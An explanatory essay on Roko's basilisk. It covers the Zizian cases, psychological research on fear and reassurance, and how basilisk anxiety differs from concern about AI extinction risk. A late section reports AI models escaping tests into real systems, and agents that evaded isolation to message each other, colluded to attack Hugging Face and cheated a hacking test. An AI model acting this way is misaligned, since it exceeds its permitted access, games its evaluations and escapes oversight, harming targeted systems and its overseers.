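In 2025, the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to expect hostile AIs to join forces against her, and that they would have her "tortured until the end of the universe" unless she gave up trying to save the world.

Outsiders call her followers the Zizians. Courthouse News reports that the group has roughly ten known members and that LaSota came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016. *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) describes a group with strong views on those subjects and on AI. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that seven members were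 in jail in three states in early 2026, all awaiting trial.

In California, prosecutors accuse two members, Dao and Leatham, of attacking their landlord, Curtis Lind, in 2022. Lind survived and shot one of their companions dead. Prosecutors have charged another member, Snyder, with murdering Lind in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* reports that the judge in Dao and Leatham's case allowed a late change of lawyers and set a new trial date in August 2026. Prosecutors were then considering separate trials because the court had not decided whether Dao was mentally fit to stand trial.

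Authorities accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, during a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025. WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native* reports that another agent fired back, wounding Youngblut and killing her companion, Felix Bauckholt. Youngblut could face the death penalty if convicted. In July 2026, her lawyer said he had waited 18 months for the evidence and received only a limited part of it, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) reports that a hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year.

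Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents, Richard and Rita, who were shot at home on New Year's Eve 2022. *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) quotes the prosecutor as saying he was "very certain" that she was in the house and had arranged the killings, though someone else may have pulled the trigger. He didn't know who her accomplices were. Zajko had denied the killings in a 2025 letter to the media.

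LaSota herself reportedly faces gun, drug and trespassing charges following her arrest in western Maryland in 2025 with Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank. In March 2026, her lawyer told a federal judge that she might be unable to understand the proceedings. CP24's *leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) reports that she wanted to represent herself, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reports that the judge ordered an assessment of her competence. On 12 November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself in the federal gun case. The latest reports on all these cases describe charges and preliminary hearings, and none mentions a conviction for any of the deaths.

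LaSota's blog is evidence that the idea of future torture by AIs troubled her, but not that Roko's argument led anyone to kill. She feared nearly the reverse of what Roko described. Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people who do too little to save the world, whereas LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for continuing to try. Anyone who gave in to that threat would stop trying, and giving in to either threat would not require attacking a landlord, a border agent or a member's parents.

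In the published reports, no defendant is accused of killing to please or escape a future AI, and LaSota's fears don't show what her followers believed. The group's members also had other intense convictions, lived closely together, and had disputes with people around them. With about ten people and so many possible influences, nobody can isolate the effect of one thought experiment. People who were already in distress or drawn to extreme conclusions may also have found the basilisk more gripping than others did.

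Many people know the argument and have hurt nobody. The 1,521 respondents who knew it in 2016 are a small fraction of those who have come across it since. This rules out violence as a common result, though the argument might still contribute to violence in a rare case.

Some of those respondents had worried about a group like this one. Asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk were dangerous, 330 of 1,509 people (22%) chose an answer that mentioned social reasons. The survey's example of a social reason was that a cult might use them. The concern is reasonable, because a leader could frighten followers with a false argument as easily as with a true one, but the reports don't show that LaSota did this.

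Anna Salamon directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to LessWrong. Commenting on the Zizians, she said that many people expect AI either to solve every problem or to kill everyone, and that this view is already "a chunk of the way" towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Her concern is broader than the basilisk, because people can hold this view without having heard of it.

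## How fear changes judgement

Some of the newcomers who told LessWrong they were afraid of the basilisk stayed afraid after receiving good explanations. Psychologists have studied several effects of fear that might explain this, but none of the studies below tested people who were worried about the basilisk. The participants were students, patients and members of the public who faced an electric shock, a bad smell or a disease, so applying the findings to readers of Roko's argument is inference.

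Research on fear also can't show that Roko's argument is wrong. The strength of the objections to it doesn't depend on whether anyone has been afraid.

### Probability neglect

Probability neglect, or paying little attention to how likely a bad outcome is, helps explain why people demand protection from risks that are frightening but very unlikely, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002). His clearest evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

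| What might happen | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20 as to avoid a 1% chance. When the risk was an electric shock, they would pay less than one and a half times as much. The shock being worse than the loss doesn't explain this, because at 99% people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing the money, while at 1% they would pay seven times as much. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that strong feelings make people more sensitive to the change from impossible to barely possible, and less sensitive to differences among the probabilities in between.

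Sunstein ran an experiment in which 83 law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. For some the risk was one in a million, and for others it was one in 100,000. Half of the students read a plain description, and half read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". With the plain description, the greater risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194. With the gruesome description, it raised the average offer from $133 to $241, a proportionally smaller increase. Sunstein expected this, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

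The one large replication, which tested another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, did not find the same effect. The original experiment asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they were certain to get their choice, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. It did not repeat the shock experiment. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's findings.

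The shocks and kisses in both original experiments were also imaginary. *Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) used real consequences. Sixty students in Geneva smelled eight unpleasant odours, including old socks and faeces, and said how much they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. They then chose between gambles with smells, such as a 2% chance of a worse smell or a 50% chance of a milder one, and between gambles with money, in which each loss equalled the price they had put on a smell.

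The researchers had usable choices from 48 students. These students took the smaller chance of the worse outcome 72% of the time when the gamble involved money, but only 56% of the time when it involved smells. With smells, they more often accepted a high chance of something mildly unpleasant to avoid a low chance of something worse. At the end, the researchers played out one randomly selected decision for each student. Of the 35 students whose gamble was on a smell, 11 lost, compared with one of the 18 whose gamble was on money.

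Other experiments with real outcomes have had mixed results. Von Helversen and colleagues count four that support the original finding, one that found the opposite and two that found no effect. They also mention two studies with real electric shocks in which people treated probabilities much as they usually do with money. More recently, *Beyond Lotteries* combined four datasets on 240 people. Its model predicted choices about outcomes such as medicines' side effects better when it let feelings alter the weight of a probability, but this didn't improve its predictions of choices about money. Fear probably does make people less sensitive to probability, but the $7 and $10 figures don't reliably show how much less.

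### Feelings as a guide to risk

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's feelings about a risk often differ from what they think about it, and that when this happens the feelings often determine what they do. Sunstein describes two kinds of experiment they discuss. In one, people waited through a countdown to a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability of getting one made no difference. In the other, people said how much they would pay for risky investments. They offered less when a loss was more likely, but reported about the same amount of worry.

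If worry works like this more generally, being terrified of the basilisk is poor evidence that the threat is likely. A reader may understand every objection to Roko's argument, conclude that the danger is negligible, and still feel frightened. Her fear may only mean that she can still picture the punishment, though she might take it as a sign that she doesn't really accept the objections.

Fear may also affect judgement differently from other unpleasant emotions. Lerner and Keltner proposed in 2000 that each emotion comes with its own way of interpreting events. Frightened people tend to see a situation as uncertain and out of their control, while angry people feel more certain and more in control. Their *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) reported that fearful people made more pessimistic estimates of risk and more cautious choices, whereas angry people's estimates and choices resembled those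 of happy people. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Lerner and three colleagues studied 973 Americans, leading some to feel afraid about the attacks of September 2001 and others to feel angry. The frightened group thought further harm more likely and planned more precautions.

A recent replication supports only part of this. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans. It found the predicted links for optimism about risk in general, about good events and about ambiguous ones, but not for optimism about bad events or for willingness to take risks. Chambers (2024), who handled the paper's peer review, gave his verdict in the title *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki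 and colleagues tried to change attitudes to risk by bringing a good or bad experience to mind. They found no systematic effect and doubted that fear had caused earlier results, though people who felt better did take more risks.

The failure with bad events matters here because a future punishment is a bad event, so it would be wrong to tell a frightened reader that psychologists have proved her fear is inflating her estimate of the danger. The finding that worry responds weakly to probability is more useful to her because it applies even if her estimate is right.

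### Dread

Waiting for something unpleasant can be so uncomfortable that some people will accept more pain to shorten the wait. Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, gave 32 volunteers electric shocks to the foot while scanning their brains. The volunteers then chose between shocks of different strengths after different delays, none longer than 27 seconds. When the strengths were equal, most preferred to get the shock over with. Nine sometimes took a stronger shock to avoid waiting for a weaker one. While those nine waited, activity in parts of the brain that respond to pain rose faster than it did in the other volunteers. The researchers suggested that dread comes partly from paying attention to the expected pain.

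Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern over longer periods in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*. They used real shocks up to 15 minutes away and imaginary dental appointments up to about eight months away. Pain generally seemed worse the longer people had to wait for it, although each extra delay made less difference. People were less keen to get the pain over with sooner when the researchers described the choice in terms of relief.

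Taking the stronger shock isn't necessarily a mistake, because dread is unpleasant in itself. Someone afraid of the basilisk may feel a similar urge to act, such as by giving money or changing career, to stop waiting. But the volunteers knew that a shock was coming and that their choice would end the wait, whereas a donation can't end the wait for an AI that may never exist. The donor might feel better for a day and then wonder whether she had given enough.

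### Trying not to think about it

Since the AI supposedly threatens only people who have thought about it, an obvious response is to stop thinking about it. Yudkowsky's angry comment under Roko's post told readers not to think in detail about distant blackmailers. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* also recommends leaving the subject alone, though it notes that this is hard to do.

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) showed how hard it is to suppress a thought in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. They asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. The students failed more than once a minute on average. In the next five minutes they were free to think of the bear, and they did so more than students who had been trying to think of it from the start. In a second experiment,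 students who had a red Volkswagen ready as a replacement thought showed less of this rebound.

Wegner later proposed that a person suppressing a thought looks for other things to think about but also keeps checking that the unwanted thought hasn't returned, and that this checking keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) combined 31 studies in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* and found that unwanted thoughts consistently rebounded after people stopped trying to suppress them. While people were still trying, they had more of the unwanted thoughts only if they were also doing something else that took mental effort.

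Suppression doesn't always backfire. In *Improving Mental Health by Training the Suppression of Unwanted Thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) trained 120 adults online for three days. Participants looked at a word that reminded them of a particular fear and practised stopping the feared scene from coming to mind. Those who practised on their fears later found them less vivid and felt less anxious about them, with no sign of a rebound. They were learning a specific skill by briefly facing a reminder, which is very different from guarding against a thought all day.

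"Do not think about it" is especially bad advice for someone worried about the basilisk if the reason given is that thinking is dangerous. She then has to watch constantly for the thought, and each time it returns, she seems to have put herself at risk again. Telling her "You can stop whenever you like, because nothing depends on it" gives the same advice without the threat. The experiment in which people thought of a red Volkswagen to avoid thinking of a white bear also suggests that turning to something definite, such as a film or a conversation, would help her more than trying to keep her mind empty.

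### When a thought seems to cause harm

Clinicians use the term thought-action fusion for two related beliefs: that thinking of an event makes it more likely, and that having a bad thought is almost as immoral as acting on it. A man who pictures his father in a car crash may feel that he has put his father in danger. Shafran, Thordarson and Rachman (1996) measured both beliefs in *Thought-Action Fusion in Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*. Berle and Starcevic (2005), in *Thought–Action Fusion*, found these beliefs in people with other anxiety disorders too, so noticing one in oneself is not enough for a diagnosis.

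In *Thought-Action Fusion as a Causal Factor in the Development of Intrusions* (1999), Rassin, Merckelbach and colleagues deliberately led some volunteers to believe that a thought could harm someone. They connected all the volunteers to a machine that supposedly read brain activity, and told them it could detect the word "apple" in their thoughts. They told 19 of them that thinking of the word might also give another person an electric shock unless they quickly pressed a button. The other 26 heard nothing about a shock. Although the machine couldn't read thoughts and nobody was in danger, the 19 thought of apples more often, felt more uncomfortable and tried harder to avoid the thought than the others did.

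This experiment resembles the basilisk more closely than the others do. An apparent expert had given the 19 volunteers a reason to think that a thought could do harm, so they weren't being superstitious. Roko's readers were in a similar position, and Yudkowsky's reaction may have made their reason seem better than it was.

Roko's argument differs from thought-action fusion because it gives a reason why knowing about the AI could make someone a target. A man who fears that picturing a car crash will cause one can't explain how the thought would do so. Dismissing the fear of the AI as a symptom therefore doesn't answer Roko's argument. The answer is that a person can't learn what the real AI will decide by imagining one. A reader who accepts this has no further reason to think that each new thought adds to the danger. If she still feels that it does, the feeling has become much more like thought-action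 fusion.

### What reassurance does

In the clinical sense, seeking reassurance means asking again for information you already have in order to feel less anxious. It is common in OCD and often brings relief for a short time. In *An Experimental Analysis of Hypochondriasis*, Abramowitz and Moore (2007) exposed people with severe health anxiety to things that set off their worries. Those who could then check their bodies or ask for reassurance felt better at once, while the others felt better more gradually. The people who got reassurance therefore missed the chance to learn that their anxiety would have faded without it.

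Repetition can also weaken confidence. In *Repeated Checking Causes Memory Distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt had healthy volunteers turn off and check a virtual gas stove 20 times. The volunteers remembered the last check as accurately as people who had spent the time checking something else, but less vividly and with less confidence. Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006) found the same with a real stove in *Repeated Checking Really Does Cause Memory Distrust*. Rereading a refutation many times is a different task, but it might also leave a person less sure that she understands it, even though her understanding hasn't changed.

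Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*, combined 14 randomised trials covering 3,828 patients to find out whether diagnostic tests give lasting reassurance to people whose symptoms are unlikely to mean serious illness. The tests did not reduce patients' worry about illness or their general anxiety, though they may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor. Only three of the trials measured worry about illness, so a small benefit remains possible.

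In exposure and ritual prevention, a treatment for OCD, patients gradually face what they fear and practise not performing their rituals, which for many include asking for reassurance. The treatment doesn't try to supply a better answer each time the worry returns. Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues (2005) tested it in a randomised trial with 122 adults. Of the patients who started the treatment, 62% improved substantially, compared with 8% of those who took a placebo.

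Relatives can also change how they respond. Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, studied 124 anxious children. Some had therapy themselves. For the rest, only the parents met the therapist. They learned to stop going along with the child's anxious habits, and instead to acknowledge the fear and say they were confident the child could cope with it. These children did as well as those who had therapy.

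Both treatments include much more than withholding reassurance, so the trials can't show how much withholding it contributes. The trials also don't imply that a first explanation is harmful. Someone who has never heard why the AI would do better to bluff learns something from being told. The problem begins when she asks for the same explanation again because the first one didn't make her certain.

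### One reader, step by step

Suppose a woman called Nora learns about the basilisk from a video. This invented example applies the research above to a case that nobody has studied.

The video describes the punishment in detail, and Nora pictures it without asking how likely it is. She considers only the two possibilities the video mentions: an AI will punish her unless she helps it, or no such AI will exist. Given those two, helping seems like an easy way to protect herself. It doesn't occur to her that an AI might punish people *for* helping. She can't rule the threat out, which seems reason enough to take it seriously, and she goes to bed an hour late.

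The next evening Nora looks for a flaw in the argument. She finds five articles that dismiss it and one post that defends it. Sunstein describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people received conflicting information from government and industry about a danger. They gave more weight to the alarming version, whichever side it came from. If Nora does the same, the one post will outweigh the five articles. Sunstein also cites studies in which talking about an unlikely risk made people more worried, even when most of the talk was believable reassurance. Reading about the AI for three hours may therefore make it more vivid to her, whatever the articles conclude.

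She then finds a good answer: the AI would do better to bluff. She feels relieved and has learned something, so the evening she spent searching was worthwhile.

In the morning she thinks of an exception. The programmers might have built the AI so that it had to carry out its threats. Her relief disappears, and the danger seems as great as it did when she watched the video. But the exception covers only a small part of what she first feared. Suppose, for illustration, that the answer dealt with 99 of every 100 ways the threat might have worked. An AI that can't bluff is one of the remaining ways, but it was already one of them when she felt relieved. She should raise her estimate of the danger only if the exception shows her that the answer covered less than she thought.

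Nora instead now believes that an answer has to deal with every AI she can imagine, so any exception she can imagine defeats it. By that standard no answer will ever be enough, because she can invent an exception in a minute and may need days to answer it. Each answer also brings a moment of relief, which makes her more likely to search again. By the end of the second week she is spending two hours a day on the subject, and the AIs she worries about have become steadily stranger and less likely.

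She decides to stop thinking about it, partly because she fears that thinking about it makes her a target. She begins checking whether the thought has gone, which brings it back. She takes its return as a sign that some part of her knows the danger is real, though a simpler explanation is that she has been checking for it all day.

### Asking for proof that harm is impossible

Nora's central error is to demand proof that the AI could not possibly harm her. Sunstein opens his essay with a remark by John Weingart, who had tried to find a site for radioactive waste in New Jersey. Weingart noticed that telling worried people a danger is unlikely doesn't comfort them "unless one can prove that harm is absolutely impossible", which nobody can do. This fits Rottenstreich and Hsee's idea that strong feelings exaggerate the step from impossible to barely possible. It also fits the finding that, even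 without fear, people value cutting a risk from 1% to zero far more than cutting it from 4% to 3%.

In Nora's defence, it is reasonable to want stronger evidence when more is at stake. Manufacturers should test aircraft engines more thoroughly than toasters. But engineers decide how low an engine's failure rate must be and stop testing when the engine meets that standard, because no engine could pass a test that required failure to be impossible.

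Nora might answer that engineers have failure rates to work with and she has none. Sunstein accepts that when nobody can assign probabilities, people may do well to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. But the worst case if she helps is that a rival AI tortures her for it, which is no better than the worst case if she refuses. The rule therefore doesn't favour helping, which also has drawbacks. She can't prove that helping is harmless either, so if she applied her own standard to both options, she would have to reject both.

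She may also worry that she has misunderstood the answers and is still vulnerable. The subject is difficult, so she could well have misunderstood something, but misunderstanding a few articles about decision theory would not give her the knowledge of the AI that the threat requires.

*Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2025) found no link between a general inability to tolerate uncertainty and how people make emotionally charged decisions in a sample of the general public. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broad claim that this trait makes people like Nora judge badly. Nora may handle uncertainty well when she chooses a mortgage or waits for a medical result.

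She can also ask whether a new exception gives her evidence that helping would make her safer, rather than whether any imaginable AI could hurt her. An AI that can't bluff gives her no such evidence, because its programmers might equally have built it to punish people who helped a rival. She can leave that exception unanswered and go out for the evening. Patients in exposure and ritual prevention practise something similar when they resist the urge to ask for reassurance again. If she can't do this alone and the thoughts keep interrupting her work or sleep, a therapist who offers that treatment would help more than another article about the basilisk. She will probably still feel uneasy for a while, as people did when they went without reassurance about their health, but the feeling can fade without another argument.

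## Telling this fear from well-founded concern about AI

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the risk surged and that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

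Hubinger's concern differs from the basilisk, the threat of punishment that Nora has just learned to leave alone. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he considers the risk from current models low, but fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. If its goals weren't the ones its makers intended, it might kill people because they were in its way.

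Five questions help to separate fear of the basilisk from well-founded concern about AI. None can prove a claim true or false, but together the answers show how well supported it is.

| Question | Roko's basilisk | AI could cause human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the danger depend on my thinking about it? | Yes | No |
| Is there evidence besides the argument? | No | Some, from present AI systems |
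| On that evidence, is the recommended act better than its opposite? | Nobody can tell | Yes for closer monitoring, disputed for a halt |
| Can others check it? | No | Partly |
| Would I accept the reasoning if it were not frightening? | Probably not | Perhaps, with doubts about the figure |

### Dangers that depend on knowing

Roko's AI threatens only people who have thought about it. A superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill people who had never heard of AI, so reading about extinction doesn't put the reader in danger.

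Some real dangers do depend on what a person knows. A witness to a gangland murder is at risk because of what she saw, and the steps that could lead to harm are easy to explain. The killers exist, they may find out that she saw them, and silencing her could keep them out of prison. Nobody can give equivalent steps for the basilisk. If a danger seems to depend on thinking about it, the sensible response is to ask how the thought would lead to harm.

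*Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that either thinking about the subject is dangerous, and people shouldn't do it, or it isn't, and worrying is mostly a waste of time. This is reasonable advice when the supposed danger comes from thinking about it, but it would be poor advice about the risk of extinction from AI, because people can't fix a faulty technology without thinking about its faults.

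### What people have observed

The argument that AI could cause human extinction draws partly on how real AI systems behave. PBS reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated one such incident. The incident involved 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their operators meant to keep them apart, but the agents found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They had found a general way to cheat on a test of hacking skill. The break-in was unauthorised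 whether or not "rogue" is the right word for it. Moody dislikes the word because it makes software sound human.

To get from an AI that cheats on a test to one that kills everyone, someone has to argue that superintelligence is coming, that its goals will go wrong, and that people won't be able to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is more measured. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, though he thinks that chasing it could still do lesser, avoidable harms.

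The sceptics are right that the incidents don't justify a figure of 10%. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody can calculate the probability from past cases because there are none. Someone equally well informed might say 1%. But the incidents are evidence about one step of the argument, whether developers can reliably control what they build. If the agents had stayed where their operators put them, that would have been a small reason to worry less. Nobody has observed anything that gives a similar reason to worry more or less about the basilisk.

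### Who can check

In a second article, Fortune (2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. That is a fair criticism of his post, since people can resign out of sincere conviction and still be mistaken.

Others doubt that the warnings are sincere. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Axios replies that its reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried. Axios thinks it would be reckless to ignore these people because they see models that the public hasn't, but this also means that readers have to trust them without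 being able to check what they say.

METR's work reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers, who had seen material that Anthropic hasn't published, wrote that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

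In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it noted in its report that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". This is consistent with the view of Hubinger, who considers current models low-risk but worries about later ones.

Outsiders can examine the models and give reasons for disagreeing with the company that made them. They can't check Hubinger's 10% in the same way, and the public has to rely on METR's account of what it saw in private. Many people have checked Roko's reasoning about the basilisk, but there is no AI to examine.

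### Whether the advice follows

Someone who wants to obey the basilisk can't tell whether helping it would make her safer, since a rival AI might punish her for it. It is clearer how to respond to the incidents of 2026. If agents have been escaping from tests, it makes sense to watch them more closely, and it would be strange to take the escapes as a reason to watch them less.

Larger measures are harder to judge, and a person can accept that the risk is serious but remain unsure whether to support a halt. Reason's review describes Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal as in effect outlawing promising progress. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that developers who believe in the danger think stopping on their own would hand the lead to whoever worries about it least. Stopping alone might therefore make things worse, though an agreement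 that bound every developer might help.

### Taking away the fear

Replacing the threat in an argument with a reward, and keeping the rest, helps show how much of the argument's force comes from fear. Suppose a rumour spreads that a future AI will give a palace to everyone who helped to create it, because the prospect of palaces will make people help. Nora would hardly give up her savings for this. She would ask why the AI would give out palaces once it existed, and whether anyone had promised her one. Both questions apply equally to the threatened punishment.

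A pleasant version of the extinction claim might be that engineers see a 10% chance of their new reactor making electricity almost free within ten years. The reactor has surprised them in tests, and outside inspectors have seen some of the data. Nora would probably find this interesting, doubt the figure, and remember that the engineers own shares in the reactor, but she wouldn't dismiss the claim as nonsense.

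This test is for judging how much to believe a claim. People can reasonably act on weaker evidence when more is at stake, so it would be a mistake to wait for as much proof of a danger to everyone as of a claim that an electricity bill will be low.

Nora can also worry about a well-founded danger in an unhelpful way. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* lists several reasons why someone might be thinking about extortion: the topic is important, it is merely interesting, they are caught in a spiral that no longer has much to do with the original question, or they were already anxious and settled on extortion as the explanation for their anxiety. The same reasons apply to thinking about extinction, and according to the post, it is hard for the person to tell which one applies to them. But if Nora reads the same news for two hours every night, she isn't making anyone safer, whether the risk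 is 10% or 0.1%.

### Is it all religion?

Beth Singler, the anthropologist who described the anxiety on LessWrong, reads the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning beliefs and practices that resemble religion among people who regard them as secular. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and applies the same reading to the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with a will of its own. Singler finds this notable because the communities involved define their rationality in opposition to religion. She makes the same point about a secular community taking up religious ideas in The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*

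Roko's basilisk does resemble a religious idea. Its AI is an almost all-powerful judge that holds people responsible only once they have heard the message and may punish them after death, though they can hope to escape by giving money. But Singler (2016) doesn't offer this resemblance as a refutation. In a summary of her research, she says that she won't debate the argument's logic or validity, because her subject is how such groups draw a moral boundary between the religious and the secular.

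Ruby Thelot draws a stronger conclusion in an essay published by the Social Science Research Council in February 2026. He treats warnings of AI catastrophe as another prophesied apocalypse, "no different than the ones of yesteryears", and infers that they matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. This doesn't follow. A good essay could show how epidemiologists' warnings echo the plagues in the Book of Exodus, but it wouldn't help a health minister decide whether to stock vaccines.

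Failed prophecies are a better reason for doubt. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions the Y2K computer bug and Malthus's predictions about population, and notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. This is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less. Yet, as Shariatmadari says, someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Nobody would survive a correct forecast of extinction, so people can only ever look back on failed ones.

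### Is it Pascal's wager?

The writer Cory Doctorow makes a related charge in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). On a panel with Doctorow in Montreal, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had said several times that the possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. This reminded Doctorow of Pascal's wager, and he asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says that more than $1.4 trillion has gone into AI, and that however much more people spend without reaching superintelligence, someone can always say it needed a little more.

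The money is a better argument against the people trying to build superintelligence than against Bengio, who wants to guard against it. But Doctorow's question is a good one for both. Someone who warns of a danger should be able to say what would make her less worried. Hubinger, for example, should worry less if it turns out that AI systems can't improve themselves much, or if researchers find a way to align a superintelligence. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that won't show he was wrong, because he thinks survival is more likely than not. A believer in the basilisk can't name a discovery that should make her less worried, because an AI that hasn't punished anyone yet might always do so later.

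It is fair to accuse people of Pascalian reasoning if they argue only that a disaster is possible, but not if they put its probability at one in ten. The victim of Pascal's mugging acts on a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, whereas people routinely insure their homes against fires that are far less likely than 10%. Even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be serious, since a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million deaths on average.

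A probability estimate needs reasons behind it, however large the number. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko jokes that there is a two-percent chance of blogs bringing the planets into alignment within a decade. Someone could equally say that the basilisk has a 10% chance of existing. The reply to Doctorow therefore depends on evidence, such as the agents' observed behaviour. If Doctorow is right that current methods won't lead to intelligence, the true probability may be tiny. But then he and Bengio disagree about AI, and comparing Bengio to Pascal doesn't help to settle the disagreement. Calling the models word-guessing programs doesn't help either, since programs of that kind broke into real computer systems.

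One person may still have only a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nora's $100 donation to a research group would lower the risk by one in a trillion. That would save 0.008 lives on average, whereas $100 spent on the bednets in Wilkinson's example would save 0.05. She could accept Hubinger's estimate and still reasonably buy bednets. Barrett's theory might also let her ignore such a small chance. Governments and AI companies don't have this excuse, because their decisions could change the risk by much more.

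### Guilt by association

Burneko's essay, published the week Coxon resigned, uses the basilisk to explain the people who work on AI. He describes the version in which the wise course is to help build the AI, and says it is popular among "tech-industry guys". He thinks that alarmed insiders want everyone to accept AI as inevitable, and that the basilisk makes people forget they could decide against it. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) makes a similar charge against the investor Peter Thiel and other wealthy backers of AI, accusing them of a cult-like hope of becoming digital gods.

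Neither piece is good evidence about what motivates people in the industry. Coxon left his job, which is the opposite of what the basilisk demands. Burneko says that the insiders overwhelmingly don't want to halt or slow development, but within days Hiscott and Hendrycks reported calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives. Burneko can fairly answer that the companies have kept building. He is also right that people could decide not to build a dangerous AI, which is what Roko recommended in 2010.

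Readers of such essays may dismiss the danger of extinction from AI because they associate it with the basilisk. Both claims assume that superintelligence is possible, and Yudkowsky is prominent in the history of both, but otherwise they almost contradict each other. Roko's AI follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), so its designers have succeeded in giving it humane goals, whereas the extinction argument is about designers who fail to do so. Refuting one claim therefore does not refute the other.

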